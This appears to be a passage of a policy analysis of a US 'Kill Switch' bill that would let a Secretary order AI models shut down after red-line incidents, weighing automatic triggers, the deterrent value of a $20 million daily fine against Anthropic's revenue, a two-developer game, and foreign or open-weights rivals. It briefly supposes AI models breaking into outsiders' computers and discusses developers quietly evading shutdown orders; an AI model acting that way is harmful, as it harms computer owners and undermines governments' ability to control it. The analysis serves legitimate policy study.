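An automatic trigger would leave less room for abuse. If every model that broke into an outsider's computer had to be shut down for a week, no official could exempt a model that the Pentagon needed or single out a company that had criticised the president. Someone would still have to define a break-in and establish that one had occurred. A legislature that writes the definition in advance does not know whose model will break in first, so the definition is hard to aim at one company.

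That protection weakens if an official can revise the rule later. The Kill Switch bill fixes its list of incidents in law but has the Secretary redefine each year which companies and models it covers. A Secretary could try to write those definitions to target one disfavoured company, although the rules would be public and a court could review them. Investigators could also search one company's records more thoroughly than another's.

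An automatic trigger removes more discretion for some red lines than for others. People would mostly argue about whether a break-in was permitted, which records can often settle. But the Beijing scientists' line is against "unduly" increasing power, and whoever interpreted that word would have nearly as much freedom as an official with no rule at all.

### What a fine of $20 million a day would do

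Under the bill, a developer that defied a shutdown order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Over the quarter's 92 days, that is:

$17 billion ÷ 92 ≈ $185 million a day

$20 million ÷ $185 million ≈ 11%

A company that stopped a model would keep some of its customers and save some costs. If it did neither, defying the order would be cheaper than obeying it for any model that brought in more than 11% of revenue. Suppose instead that a model brings in 40% of revenue, half of its sales move to an older model, and half of the lost revenue would have gone on computing costs. Stopping it would then cost about $18.5 million a day in profit, slightly less than the fine. If the company had no older model to offer, stopping would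 cost $37 million a day, and defying the order would be cheaper.

The actual fine would also probably be below the maximum, because the Secretary would have to consider the company's good faith, its record and whether it had disclosed the violation itself. A fixed fine also deters less as a company grows. Figures in the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) imply revenue of about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, when the same fine would have been 22% of daily revenue. The EU's maximum, 3% of annual turnover, grows with the company. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, it would be about $2 billion, which the American fine would take roughly 100 days to reach.

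Developers face stronger pressures to obey than fines. The Secretary could ask the Attorney General to sue, and executives who ignored a judge's order could be held in contempt of court. A company could also lose government business. Anthropic told the California court that the Pentagon's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would equal 100 days of maximum fines.

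Developers also face heavy pressure to keep selling. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months. The $70 billion comes to about $192 million a day, more than the company's average daily revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic could hardly afford to lose its best-selling model for long, but it also could not risk frightening investors by defying the government.

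Anthropic's conduct in 2026 suggests that a large American developer would obey and then sue. In June it switched off two models within hours while disputing the order. In its dispute with the Pentagon, it risked billions in revenue by refusing to give way, but it did so openly, offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and went to court. Quiet evasion is more plausible than open defiance. A company might report an incident late, or read an order as covering fewer copies than the Secretary meant. If it had a 10% chance of being caught, the expected fine would be only $2 million a day, about 1% of Anthropic's daily revenue. The bill's audits would therefore probably improve compliance more than a larger fine would.

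### Two developers and one rule

Competition makes a voluntary stop harder than a compulsory one. A start-up founder quoted in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) says that the companies want to win against each other and that "holding a model back is expensive".

A simple game shows why, with invented numbers. Developers A and B each sell a model that has crossed the same red line. If both carry on, each earns $10 billion a year. If one stops alone, it earns $4 billion from older models while its rival earns $16 billion. If both stop, each earns $9 billion from older models. Every dangerous model in use also costs each company an expected $3 billion a year through accidents, lawsuits and lost public trust. After subtracting that cost, they earn, in billions of dollars:

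| | B stops | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | A 9, B 9 | A 1, B 13 |
| **A carries on** | A 13, B 1 | A 4, B 4 |

A earns more by carrying on, whatever B does. It earns 13 instead of 9 if B stops, and 4 instead of 1 if B carries on. B faces the same choice, so both carry on and earn 4 each, although each would earn 9 if both stopped. The clauses that let companies relax their safeguards when a rival does so are a response to this problem.

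A rule that binds both developers removes the cost of stopping alone. To deter violations, the fine has to exceed $4 billion a year, the most that either developer could gain by breaking the rule while the other obeyed. The Kill Switch bill's maximum fine comes to $7.3 billion a year, which would be enough in this example if the chance of paying it were above about 55%.

The game assumes that both models cross the line at the same time. If only one does, the rule stops only that model, and its developer loses customers to the rival just as it would by stopping voluntarily. The rule still helps before either model crosses the line, because both companies face the same penalty for carelessness and neither gains as much by cutting back on safety work.

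The shutdown also has to cover use inside the company. In 12 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers gave competitive advantage as a reason for a developer to keep a model to itself if it speeds up AI research. One researcher estimated that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. A developer that stopped selling such a model but kept using it could come out of the shutdown further ahead of its competitors.

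### Rivals outside the rule

Suppose a foreign developer not bound by the rule takes $5 billion in sales from both A and B while they are stopped. Each then earns $4 billion, the same as if both had carried on, so they no longer gain from a common rule.

The Kill Switch bill could apply to a foreign company, since its definition of a covered company does not mention nationality. But a company with no American assets or customers could ignore the fine.

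Open-weights models weaken the result further, because customers can switch to a free download that no order can withdraw. Hugging Face's staff made a similar switch in July, when commercial models refused to analyse the break-in. The bill covers only companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, so it would not cover a developer that only published weights. When updating the definitions, the Secretary would have to consider how developers release their weights, and could extend the bill to more developers, but not to copies people already had.

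Supporters of international red lines reply that governments can limit market access to developers that face an equivalent rule. If the foreign developer's $10 billion comes from customers in A's and B's home countries, those countries can remove the gain by imposing this condition. The IDAIS statement proposes the condition and also calls for broad access to AI's benefits, which would give governments a reason to join. Countries that export the most advanced chips could also sell them only to data centres in states that enforce the same shutdown rules.

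Neither lever does much against a developer that earns its money at home, has a domestic source of chips or gives its weights away.

Both levers also require other governments to believe the conditions are about safety. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes governments as increasingly wary of Washington's control over the models they use. It also cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch". Foreign governments would find such conditions easier to accept if an international body, rather than Washington, decided who had met them.
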